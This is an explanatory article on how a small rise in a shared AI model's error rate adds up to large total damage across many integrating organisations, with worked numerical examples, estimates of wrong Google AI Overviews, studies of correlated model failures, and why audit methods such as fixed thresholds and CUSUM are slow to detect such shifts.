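# Cumulative damage from small AI errors spread across many organisations

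## One model inside many organisations

Cumulative damage from small AI errors is the harm that builds up when many organisations rely on the same AI model and it starts to make slightly more mistakes in all of them. Companies and public bodies use such models to review contracts, process claims, answer customers and write software. Each organisation accepts that the models will get a certain share of this work wrong.

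Every one of these organisations can stay within its own limit while the total damage becomes large. An organisation usually sets its limit as a share of its own tasks, such as three mistakes in a hundred. The total damage depends on the number of mistakes, which grows with the number of organisations and the amount of work they hand over, even if the share stays the same. So when a model gets a little worse, thousands of managers can find their own figures acceptable without any of them being careless.

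### From the provider to the people affected

A provider is a company that develops an AI model or serves it to customers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An integrator is an organisation that builds a provider's model into its own product or work. One example is Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts. It moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic brought out a competing legal product, according to Sacra's investment-research profile *Anthropic*. The people whose contracts, claims or complaints are handled with a model's help may not know that AI was involved.

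The chain can be longer than this. Sacra notes that the coding tool Cursor runs one of its own models, Composer 2.5, on top of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A software firm that uses Cursor therefore depends on Moonshot's work without dealing with Moonshot.

Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party generally sees and controls only the parts of a system it manages itself, and that typically nobody can observe the whole. For example, a health insurer might use a model to recommend which treatments to pay for. The model's provider receives the doctor's notes and the policy wording and returns a recommendation, but rarely learns whether it was right. The insurer finds out weeks later, if at all, when a patient appeals and someone rereads the file. The patient sees only their own refusal. The insurer sees outcomes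 only for its own cases, so it has no way of knowing whether a hundred other insurers are having the same problem.

Some providers see even less. When a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other companies can run it on their own machines, and the developer may not even receive the requests. Sacra mentions American firms that serve Moonshot's Kimi K3 this way and promise to retain no customer data.

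An integrator that does notice more errors may also struggle to trace their source. Neumann and Singh illustrate this with an imaginary mental-health chatbot for a company's staff. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate AI service classes the case as a crisis, and a language model then writes a reply suited to a crisis, so a passing complaint ends up as a formal report. No single part has to have failed for this to happen, and testing the language model alone would reveal nothing wrong. The paper is conceptual and offers no measurements, but its point matters particularly for small changes, because an integrator whose error rate creeps up has its own instructions, filters and databases to suspect before it suspects the model.

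### How many organisations depend on the leading models

OpenAI (2026) gives the largest count, reporting in August 2026 that it reached more than two million businesses, twice as many as a year earlier. Not all of these are integrators. When the company passed one million, it said the figure covered every organisation paying for business use, whether through ChatGPT subscriptions for staff or through its developer platform (quoted in PYMNTS, *OpenAI Marks 1 Million Business Customer Milestone*). A firm with ten subscriptions therefore counts the same as a bank that runs its complaints department on the model.

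Anthropic's figures give more detail about heavy use. Sacra, citing the company's amended prospectus of November 2026, reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to the end of September. Together they supplied 74% of revenue. Usage charges, as opposed to subscriptions, made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which suggests that most of the money comes from customers who send the model work in bulk. Eight of the top ten companies on Fortune's list of large US firms were customers by February, according to a company statement in Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). The latest available total is from September 2025, when Anthropic counted more than 300,000 business customers.

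Google's API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October, according to an Alphabet figure reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). That was up 40% in three months. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Earlier in the year, Dresser's *The next phase of enterprise AI* put OpenAI's API traffic at more than 15 billion tokens a minute.

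These numbers only roughly indicate how many integrators there are. Counting every subscriber overstates the total, while counting only direct customers misses organisations further down the chain, such as a software firm that uses Cursor or the clients of the accounting firm PwC, which builds Anthropic's model Claude into its work for them. Even the ranking of providers depends on whose customers one counts. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that data from the company Ramp put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in business customers in April 2026. But no plausible correction would reduce the number of organisations using each leading provider's models to a handful.

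In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. A fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it, which they call a single point of failure. They add that developers and regulators have trouble keeping track of all the uses a model has, and that repairs after release disrupt the work of those who depend on it. The first edition (2025) raised the same concern and found little research on how to predict or limit such failures.

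A model used by many organisations can be a single point of failure for a slight decline in accuracy as well as for a sudden breakdown. If it starts getting three more tasks in a thousand wrong, it can do so for all its users at once. A shared shift is a change in error rate that reaches many integrators at once because they use the same model. Unlike a breakdown, which people notice, a shared shift can be small enough for every integrator to miss.

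Many integrators use more than one model, which limits how much of a company's work any one shift can affect. Sacra describes companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases come out. But this keeps changing the company's mix of models, so it has no steady past record to compare a new month with. Separately developed models may also share weaknesses because, according to Bengio and colleagues, they seem to process information in similar ways.

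### Why integrators accept some errors

An integrator's error tolerance is the highest error rate it accepts without taking special action, such as pausing the tool or giving the work back to staff. Some tolerance is reasonable because staff make mistakes too, and the fair comparison is with whatever the model replaced. A model that gets 2% of cases wrong is an improvement on a department that got 4% wrong. A model with the same error rate as the department may still be worth having if customers get their answer in a minute instead of a week.

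Checking also costs money. If an integrator handles 20,000 tasks a month and a reviewer needs five minutes to check each one, checking them all would take about 1,670 hours a month. That is the work of about ten full-time people, and paying them would cancel much of the saving from using the model. A sensible manager concentrates checking where a mistake could do serious harm, and should tolerate far fewer errors in drug doses than clumsy phrases in product descriptions.

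One reason to set the tolerance somewhat above the usual error rate is that errors vary from month to month, both by chance and because some months bring harder cases. An integrator that took special action whenever it exceeded its usual rate would do so roughly every other month, even if nothing was wrong.

This reasoning is sound for one organisation's own costs, but it leaves out harm to outsiders, except where they complain, sue or take their business elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues argue that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. A small rise in an error rate produces this kind of harm, because a patient whose claim is wrongly refused cannot tell whether the model would have made the same mistake a month earlier. An integrator also has no reason to consider the model's other customers, so it tolerates the same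 error rate as it would if it were the only one.

### An example in numbers

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 integrators each use the same model for 20,000 tasks a month, and the provider then replaces it with a version that is slightly worse at this work.

| Quantity | Value in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Integrators using the model | 1,000 |
| Tasks per integrator each month | 20,000 |
| Baseline error rate | 2.0% |
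| Error rate with the new version | 2.3% |
| Excess error rate | 0.3 percentage points |
| Error tolerance of each integrator | 3% |
| Audit sample of each integrator | 500 random tasks a month |

The baseline error rate is the share of tasks with a harmful error before the model changed. An error is harmful if it leaves somebody worse off, for example in money, time or health; a misplaced comma in an internal note does not count. The excess error rate is the rise above the baseline, in percentage points. Here it is 0.3 points, which means 15% more harmful errors than before.

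One integrator's harmful errors rise from 400 a month to 460, still below the 600 that its 3% tolerance would allow. Even a manager who knew the exact figures would have no reason, by the integrator's own standard, to act. Across the thousand integrators, the same change would add 60,000 harmful errors every month.

In practice the manager does not know the exact figures, because the integrator compares the model's results with the right answers only for an audit sample. In the example, the sample is 500 tasks drawn at random, or one in forty. On average it would contain 10 harmful errors before the change and 11.5 after it, a difference that random variation can easily hide.

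Each integrator may also have a continuity plan, a written plan for keeping essential work going when something it depends on fails. For a company that relies on an AI model, the plan might list a second model to switch to, or the staff who would do the work by hand. The condition that puts the plan into effect is called its trigger.

The example is small. Its thousand integrators are less than a tenth of the number of customers that each brought Anthropic $100,000 or more. If each task took 5,000 tokens, the whole group would use 100 billion tokens a month, which is a little over three minutes of the API traffic that Alphabet reported.

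It is less realistic in treating all the integrators as alike. As Neumann and Singh point out, the other parts of a system can amplify what a model does, dampen it or cancel it out, so a real change of version would affect some integrators badly and others not at all. If the integrators are of equal size, the total depends only on the average rise, so an uneven change that averaged 0.3 points would cause just as many harmful errors. It would be easier to discover, though, because any integrator whose error rate rose by more than one percentage point would exceed its tolerance of 3% and, if its checks were good enough to show this, would have a reason to investigate. A uniform rise of 0.3 points would not put any integrator over its tolerance.

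## How small error rates add up to large damage

Counting the extra errors is the first step in estimating the damage. The harm also depends on how many of them people catch in time, what each of the others costs, and how long the model stays worse. For a group of integrators, the total excess damage D is:

D = Σ (n × e × u × c × m)

The sign Σ is an instruction to work out the product in brackets for each integrator and add up the results. The letters stand for:

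- n: the integrator's tasks per month
- e: its excess error rate
- u: the share of errors that nobody catches before they do harm
- c: the average cost of an uncaught error
- m: the months until correction, for example until the provider repairs the model or the integrator switches to another

In the example of the thousand integrators, n × e is 20,000 × 0.003, or 60 extra errors a month for each integrator, which makes 60,000 in all. To estimate the damage in money, suppose that reviewers and customers catch one extra error in five before it does harm, and that each of the rest costs somebody $50, perhaps through a wrong charge or an afternoon on the phone. The damage is then $2,400 a month for each integrator and $2.4 million a month for the group. If six months pass before the correction, the totals are $14,400 and $14.4 million.

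An integrator might sensibly ignore a loss of $2,400 a month even if it bore all of it. A $240,000 investigation that solved the problem would pay for itself in about three days across the group, but an integrator paying for it alone would need more than eight years to recover the money.

The formula multiplies its terms, so mistakes in those terms compound. If the excess error rate, the cost and the delay could each be half or twice the assumed value, the six-month total could be anywhere from $1.8 million to $115 million.

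Multiplying averages can also mislead, because it assumes that errors are no more common where they are expensive. Suppose the error rate rises by 0.6 points at half the integrators and stays the same at the other half. The group still has 60,000 extra errors. But if the affected half handles medical claims, where an error costs $90, and the other half writes product descriptions, where an error costs $10, the monthly damage is $4.3 million instead of $2.4 million, even though the average cost per error across the two halves is still $50.

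### A real total: Google's AI Overviews

Google's Gemini models write AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. Google is both the provider and the integrator, which makes this case simpler than most, but small error rates add up in the same way.

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to test how often Google's AI overviews are right. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, The Star's reprint of the Times article, reports that Oumi analysed 4,326 searches using questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of factual questions with known answers. The results were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and 91% of the time in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. Because Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, the article estimates that the overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers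 an hour.

Other outlets published more precise totals, which differ. TechSpot gave more than 57 million wrong answers an hour. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gave 225 billion a year, or about 26 million an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and TechSpot's figure is 10% of that, which is right only if every search displays an overview. Chandler used an error rate of 9% and assumed that half of all searches display an overview.

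The share of searches that show a Google AI Overview depends on which searches are sampled. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found overviews on 51.5% of a representative set of real users' queries, but on 8.1% of trending ones. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) tested 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in spring 2026 and found overviews on 13.7% of them, rising to 64.7% for queries phrased as questions. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reported two estimates for all queries, 43% from the data firm Similarweb and 48% from its competitor Semrush. EMARKETER's *Post-purchase searches top Google AI Overview rates across the funnel* gave a figure of 86.7% for commercial searches.

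| Searches measured | Source | Share with an overview | Wrong answers an hour if all searches were like these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trending | Grossman and colleagues | 8.1% | 4 million |
| Trending | Xu and colleagues | 13.7% | 7 million |
| All queries | Search Engine Roundtable (Similarweb) | 43% | 22 million |
| Representative | Grossman and colleagues | 51.5% | 26 million |
| Commercial | EMARKETER | 86.7% | 45 million |
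| Every search shows one | Assumption behind TechSpot's total | 100% | 51 million |

Every figure in the last column assumes 5 trillion searches a year and a 9% error rate, so the twelvefold range comes entirely from the display share. The figures for all queries and for representative queries are the best guide, and they support Chandler's assumption of about half. TechSpot's total is probably about twice as high as it should be.

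The share of searches that show an overview has also grown quickly, from about 15% to 43% by Similarweb's figures. If the error rate fell from 15% to 9% over roughly the same time, the share of all searches with a wrong overview still rose from about 2.3% to 3.9%, because Google showed overviews so much more often.

The 9% figure is also disputed. Google's spokesperson Ned Adriance said that the study had "serious holes", that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, and that its questions do not reflect what people search for. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that OpenAI designed the set for models without internet access and chose questions that at least one AI model had failed, which pushes the error rate up.

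Oumi's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), describes further limits that the news coverage left out. Oumi could assess only 1,609 of the Gemini 3 overviews. When no overview appeared, its software repeated the search several times, so the sample may include overviews that an ordinary user would not have seen. Only 158 questions allowed a direct comparison of the two models, and on those the share of wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%, a difference of about eight answers.

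Webb replies to Google that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on the corrected version that Google prefers differ by no more than about three percentage points. But with an error rate of only 9%, subtracting three points would cut the estimated total number of errors by a third, from 26 million to 17 million an hour. The estimate also describes a system that Google has since replaced with Gemini 3.5, which arrived in May, according to *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026).

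Even a perfect count of wrong answers would not measure the damage, because some errors do more harm than others. One error in Oumi's test put the opening of the Bob Marley Museum in 1987 instead of 1986, which probably harmed almost nobody. Errors about health are more serious. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and got an overview for 96.4% of them. They used scoring guides in which physicians had listed what a good answer should contain and, for some questions, a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid. Where the guide listed such a claim, 22.2% of the overviews contained it. The questions were longer than typical searches and another AI model did the grading, but the result suggests that a total based on averages would miss how overviews may be especially common in the same area where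 their errors are especially harmful.

No one knows how many wrong answers people catch, either. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that users click a source cited in an overview in only about 1% of visits, but they can doubt an overview without clicking. The data analyst Stephen Punwasi got an overview stating that there were no credible reports of the wrestler Hulk Hogan's death, and saw a headline about it directly underneath. Clicking a source would often not help users check an answer, because the linked pages did not fully support 56% of the correct answers in Oumi's February test.

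All the published totals include every wrong answer, but the damage formula includes only the excess. If half of all searches show an AI overview, a rise of 0.3 percentage points in the error rate would add about 860,000 wrong answers an hour.

### Gross and net damage

The Decoder raises a fair objection to totals like these. Ordinary web pages contain mistakes too, so the test should be whether people are better informed with the overviews than without them. Gross damage is all the harm from the model's errors. Net damage subtracts the harm that would have happened without the model, so it is negative if the model reduces harm overall.

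Nobody has a good estimate of the net effect of AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in overviews were on average more credible than the others on the first page of results. For health questions, Agnoli and colleagues found that the cited sites were less credible on four of six measures. Even a credible source may not support the claim it is cited for. Of the 98,020 separate claims that Xu and colleagues checked, 4.1% conflicted with the cited pages and another 7.0% had no support in the retrieved text. They also cite a randomised experiment in which overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% and left users no more satisfied. None of these findings measures what people believed after searching, which an estimate of the net effect would require.

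The objection is strong against anyone who uses a gross total to argue for removing a model, but much weaker against a concern that models are getting worse. In the example, suppose that staff got 4% of cases wrong before the model took over, or 800 a month at each integrator, and that the model now gets 460 wrong. Across the group, gross damage is 460,000 harmful errors a month, while the net effect of using AI is 340,000 fewer errors than the staff made. The excess is the 60,000 errors that the previous version would not have made. The net reduction is a good reason to keep using AI, but it doesn't justify accepting the extra 60,000 errors if the provider could repair the new version or bring back the old one.

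A fair assessment should also count the new version's improvements. The new version may handle claims slightly worse but translate much better, and in the formula an integrator that benefits has a negative excess error rate. A provider could reasonably release a version whose total is below zero. The people whose claims it wrongly refuses would still be worse off, because better translations elsewhere don't help them.

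### When the damage is more or less than the sum

The formula treats each error as a separate event that does its own damage. That is roughly right for a wrong charge that a customer disputes and has refunded. In other cases, one error makes the next more likely or more harmful, so the damage grows faster than the number of errors.

One error can cause others when organisations copy from shared records. If a model enters the wrong diagnosis in a patient's file, a second clinic and an insurer may both act on it. Suppose each error leads to an average of r further errors, and each of those to r more. The total per original error is then 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1 / (1 − r) if r is below one. If one error in five causes another, the damage is 25% higher than from the original errors alone. If one in two does, the damage doubles. The wrong diagnosis also stays in the file after the provider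 has repaired the model, so the record can take much longer to correct than the model.

Errors can also do more damage when they fall repeatedly on the same people than when they are spread widely. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with three companies and ten excellent job candidates. If every company wrongly rejects the same two candidates, each company has an error rate of 20% and two people get no offers. If each company wrongly rejects a different two, the error rates are the same but everyone gets at least two offers. A first job offer is worth far more than a second, so the six errors do much more damage in the first case.

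Errors may also use up the capacity to correct them. Suppose an ombudsman can settle 10,000 complaints a month and receives 9,500. If complaints rise by 15%, in line with the errors in the example, the monthly total becomes 10,925 and the backlog grows by 925 a month. After six months, new complainants wait about 17 days longer than before, even if their complaints have nothing to do with AI. The same increase would cause little delay at an office with more spare capacity.

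Total damage can also be less than the sum of what each error would cause alone. If an insurer has already refused a patient's treatment because of one model's mistake, the patient loses little more when a second model makes the same mistake about it. Customers who learn that a chatbot is unreliable may start to check its answers. And when thousands of errors have the same cause, a provider that finds the cause may be able to help integrators identify the affected cases together, which is cheaper than investigating each one.

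Some losses are partly offset by other people's gains. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated a job market with 60 applicants and 30 firms, each with one place to fill. When all the firms ranked applicants with the same model, the best applicants were less likely to find a job than when firms used different models. But other applicants filled those places, and those who were hired got jobs they preferred more, because the applicants the model favoured had several offers to choose from. Counting each wrongful rejection as a job lost to society would therefore overstate the damage in such a market, though the person rejected still loses out.

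### Whether AI systems fail the same people

How much the repeated harm matters depends on how often separate systems fail the same person. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to measure this overlap. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently, which is the product of their failure rates. A result of one means the failures overlap as much as they would by chance.

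The first experiments used simple models for tasks such as predicting whether somebody has a job or health insurance. Models trained on the same examples usually made errors about the same people more often than models trained on separate examples from the same source. The two groups of models had almost identical error rates, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

Sharing a large general-purpose model had mixed effects on how much models' failures overlapped. In the image tests, failures overlapped more among separate models built from scratch than among models adapted from the shared one, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Among the adapted models, overlap was greater when developers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top than when they retrained the whole model. Many integrators today leave the provider's model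 unchanged and only write instructions for it. This resembles the method with more overlap, but the experiments used much older and smaller models.

Toups and colleagues applied a similar comparison to commercial services from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. In all eleven datasets, the services failed on the same cases more often than they would have by chance. On one set of spoken commands, the three services had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their failures had been independent, all three would have failed together on 2.7% of the commands. They did so on 12.9%, nearly five times as many. Improvements to one service did little to reduce these shared failures. When a service improved, cases that both others had failed made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed, but only about 10% of those it did fix. One update to Amazon's service corrected 78 cases that all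 three had got wrong and created 78 new shared failures.

Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 of them on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance, and more accurate models agreed more. In a separate hiring simulation, twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. Around 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been independent, though some of those rejected may have been unsuitable for the job. An integrator that uses a second model to check the first will also miss the mistakes they have in common, which raises the share of errors that nobody catches.

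*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why accurate models can fail on the same people. Suppose one applicant in a thousand belongs to an unusual but well-qualified group, and several firms train their models on the same 1,000 past cases. There is a 37% chance that the data contain nobody from this group, in which case all the models may reject its members while remaining accurate on everyone else. If five firms each collected their own 1,000 cases, the chance that all five datasets missed the group would be below 1%.

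There is a serious dispute about how to read the measurements. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data that Kim and colleagues had used. (Nikhil Garg co-wrote both papers.) They object that even independent models will tend to fail together on hard questions. Once they allowed for difficulty, most of the extra agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But the estimate of difficulty depends on which models are included. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, the models seemed hardly related, because a question that all of them failed counted as hard. The similarity emerged when they added models from other companies. They conclude that the data cannot show which explanation is right.

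Whether models fail together because a case is hard or because they share a flaw matters less for estimating damage than for deciding what to blame. Somebody whom every firm rejects is equally badly off either way, but people may fail on hard cases too. Toups and colleagues found that dermatologists overlapped in their diagnoses even more than AI models did. Evidence from forecasting points the other way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 questions about future events, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The models were from 2024, and the combined human forecast was more accurate than any of them.

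None of these studies tracks one language model through a version change at many integrators. They support the view that failures tend to fall on the same cases, but they do not show how often errors from a shared change in the model would do so.

### Why a shared shift makes the total less predictable

Shared failures make the number of errors vary more from month to month, but do not by themselves raise the expected number. Suppose that in any month each of the thousand integrators has a 10% chance of a 0.3-point rise in its error rate, lasting that month. If the rises are independent, about 100 integrators have one, and the group makes around 6,000 extra errors, rarely fewer than 4,900 or more than 7,100. If all the integrators use the same model and the rise is shared, the group makes 60,000 extra errors in one month out of ten, on average, and none in the others. The average is 6,000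 a month in both cases, but the standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically lie from the average, is about 570 in the first case and 18,000 in the second.

Insurers fear linked losses because of this wide spread. It can also raise the expected damage when the harm grows faster than the number of errors. The ombudsman's office might cope with 6,000 extra errors every month but need a year to recover from 60,000 at once.

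## Why one organisation's quality checks miss a small shift

In the example of the thousand integrators, an audit sample of 500 tasks contains 10 harmful errors on average before the model changes. But in about one month out of four, it contains fewer than 7 or more than 13 by chance. This variation is called sampling noise.

The standard error measures the typical size of the noise. For a count of errors, it equals √(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is now the number of audited tasks and p is the error rate. With 500 tasks and a rate of 2%, it is 3.1 errors. The new version of the model adds only 1.5 errors to the average sample, about half the standard error. If a manager compared a sample from the month before the change with one from the month after, the later sample would contain fewer errors about a third of the time.

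### A fixed alarm threshold

An alarm threshold is the number of errors at which a quality check raises an alarm. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes charts with fixed limits as one method for monitoring medical AI. The limit is traditionally three standard errors above the baseline. In the example, the limit is 10 + 3 × 3.13 = 19.4, so 20 or more errors set off the alarm.

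If every task has the same chance p of a harmful error, the binomial distribution gives the exact chance of an alarm in any one month:

P(alarm) = Σ C(500, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(500 − j), for j from 20 to 500

C(500, j) is the number of ways to pick j tasks out of 500. The chance of an alarm is 0.3% a month before the change and 1.3% after it. The check would therefore give a false alarm about once in 27 years, but take more than six years, on average, to raise an alarm about the real shift. Across the group, about 13 managers would get an alarm in the first month after the change, compared with three in an ordinary month, and none of the 13 would know about the others.

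A lower threshold gives more alarms of both kinds:

| Errors needed for an alarm | Chance a month at 2.0% | At 2.3% | At 3.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8% | 18% | 54% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 12% |

Fifteen errors are 3% of the sample, so the lower threshold applies the integrator's error tolerance directly to its audits. It triggers about one false alarm a year before the change and about two alarms a year afterwards. A manager could easily attribute the extra alarm to bad luck.

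The last column shows that the higher threshold often misses larger shifts too. An integrator whose true error rate had risen to 3%, the limit of its tolerance, would get no alarm in seven months out of eight. The rate would have to reach about 3.9%, nearly twice the baseline, for the chance of an alarm in a given month to reach 50%.

Larger samples reduce the noise only slowly. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many tasks, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the shift. For a rise of 0.3 percentage points, a single test needs about 32,000 audited tasks. On average, a sample of that size would contain 640 errors before the change (with a standard error of 25) and 736 after it. If the alarm were set at 716 errors, three standard errors above the baseline, the test would detect the shift nearly four times out of five. At 500 tasks a month, the integrator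 would need more than five years to collect the sample.

Even if an integrator reviewed all 20,000 of a month's tasks, it would have only about an even chance of an alarm in the first month, because the number of errors would still vary randomly.

### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

A fixed threshold ignores everything that happened in earlier months. An integrator could find 13 or 14 errors every month for a year, which would be very unlikely at the baseline rate, and never get an alarm. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, avoids this by keeping a running total of the evidence that the error rate has risen. E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for quality control, and *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) adapts it to AI systems that classify images. Each month the integrator updates the total:

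new total = max(0, old total + errors found − reference value)

The reference value lies between the number of errors expected before the shift and the number expected after it. Bourazas (2026) says in *Statistical Process Control* that the midpoint is best because it gives the shortest delay in detecting the shift for a given frequency of false alarms. In the example, the midpoint between 10 and 11.5 is 10.75, so the average month lowers the total by 0.75 before the shift and raises it by 0.75 afterwards. The total cannot fall below zero, so a long good period can't build up a negative total that would hide a later decline.

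The integrator gets an alarm when the total passes a limit, here 12. In this invented run of eight months, no single month comes close to 20 errors:

| Month | Errors found | Errors minus 10.75 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 9 | −1.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | +3.25 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 11 | +0.25 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 13 | +2.25 | 5.75 |
| 6 | 10 | −0.75 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 15 | +4.25 | 9.25 |
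| 8 | 14 | +3.25 | 12.5 (alarm) |

The limit determines how the integrator trades false alarms against delay. The software company SAS describes the usual way to choose it, which is by the average run length: the expected number of samples before an alarm. This should be long while nothing is wrong and short after a shift. A standard approximation, Siegmund's formula, gives these values for the example:

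| Average time between false alarms | Limit | Average delay in detecting the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | 5 months |
| 5 years | 12 | 12 months |
| 20 years | 20 | 22 months |
| 100 years | 30 | 35 months |

An integrator that accepts one false alarm in five years would detect the shift after about a year. Making false alarms as rare as they are with the fixed threshold of 20 errors would extend that to about two years, still far less than six. A larger audit of 5,000 tasks a month could shorten the delay to about three months, but at five minutes a task, the reviews would require two or three full-time staff.

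*KAISEN* (2026), a study of audits for clinical risk models, shows the same trade-off in simulations. The researchers introduced a shift into 48 runs covering 16 diseases and tried three limits. With the lowest limit, CUSUM caught 41 of the shifts, after an average of 1.46 periods, and gave 59 false alarms. With the highest, it caught 38, after an average of 2.87 periods, and gave 11 false alarms.

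A single integrator with a steady stream of similar tasks and a reliable baseline would probably notice a rise of 0.3 points after a year, but in that year the extra errors would do $28.8 million of damage across the group.

### Why the baseline rarely lasts long enough

CUSUM needs an accurate baseline, which is hard to get from the same small audits. After a year, an integrator has checked 6,000 tasks, and its estimate of the error rate has a standard error of 0.18 percentage points, more than half the size of the shift. If it estimated 2.2% when the true rate was 2.0%, it would set the reference value at about 11.75. The average month after the change contains 11.5 errors, so the total would tend to fall even though the model had become worse. If it estimated 1.8%, the total would tend to rise before the model had changed.

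*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) states the same limitation for a CUSUM that monitors AI models in radio networks. The CUSUM's mathematical guarantees about false alarms and detection delay hold only up to the error in the estimated baseline, and in one run that error was larger than the researchers had allowed for.

An integrator is also unlikely to leave everything else unchanged for a year. Google's AI Overviews used three generations of Gemini between October 2025 and May 2026. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in 2025 workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) named rapid vendor releases as an obstacle to monitoring. If a provider replaced its model every six months, most integrators in the example would receive the next version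 before their CUSUM had detected a problem with the current one.

Integrators change their own systems too. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems that use language models to carry out multi-step tasks. In 79% of the systems for which they had an answer, people wrote the model's instructions by hand or drafted them with a model's help. The interviewed teams valued being able to revise these instructions quickly. Any revision can move the error rate by more than 0.3 points in either direction, as can a new type of customer or a busy season with harder cases.

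An integrator's most natural response to a new version is to measure a new baseline, but this can also hide the shift. The integrator then records 2.3% as normal, and no later check will show that the rate used to be 2.0%. If it keeps the old baseline, it can still detect the rise, but not its cause. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed ran old models alongside new ones to avoid upgrades that broke their systems. This postpones a shift that comes with a new version for as long as the provider keeps the old one available.

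An integrator can learn much more by running both versions on the same tasks before it switches. Variation between one month's cases and the next's then doesn't affect the comparison, which depends only on the tasks where the versions differ. Suppose the new version fails 0.5% of tasks that the old one got right, and succeeds on 0.2% that the old one failed. A test as reliable as the one with 32,000 tasks would then need about 11,000. Ordinary auditing would still take 22 months to cover that many, but the integrator could reuse the answers for every later upgrade, as long as its work stayed similar.

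Few integrators seem to have a set of test tasks with expected answers. Three-quarters of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had none, and relied on methods such as user feedback and live trials comparing two versions. In a survey of 27 companies that sell AI products, *AlphaEval* (2026) found that 63% had low confidence in whether model updates improved their products. A quarter had no explicit criteria for judging quality, and 70% relied on developers to do the testing as a side task.

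### When the right answer is missing, late or wrong

All these calculations assume that an auditor can tell whether a result is right. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports that 18 of 20 practitioners who build AI tools for software engineering lacked a trustworthy sign that the output was good. Software should be one of the easier cases, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it passes its tests. A summary of a complaint or a recommendation about a treatment has no equivalent test.

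Reviewers' mistakes make a small shift harder to detect. Suppose they notice only 80% of the harmful errors and wrongly mark 1% of the good results as errors. The recorded error rate then rises from 2.58% to 2.82%, a smaller increase from a higher baseline. The single test would need about 65,000 audited tasks, twice as many as with perfect reviewers.

In other work, people learn the right answer only later. One of the teams in the study by Pan and colleagues used AI to help clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, and learned about mistakes only through consequences such as financial losses or delays for patients. CUSUM can't count an error until someone discovers it. If outcomes take three months to arrive, the alarm in the example comes after 15 months on average instead of 12.

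Staff may also correct errors without recording them. This prevents harm but loses some of the best evidence an integrator could have. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 10% of its drafts and staff fix four out of five before they affect anybody, which leaves the 2% baseline. If the model's own rate rises to 11.5% and staff catch the same share, harmful errors rise to 2.3%. Over the same month, corrections rise from 1,600 to 1,840, an increase of more than six standard errors. An integrator that counted corrections could notice this change in the first month. The count can also change for other reasons, since a tired team may correct less and a new manager may insist on more edits, but counting takes little work if the software already saves both the draft and the final version.

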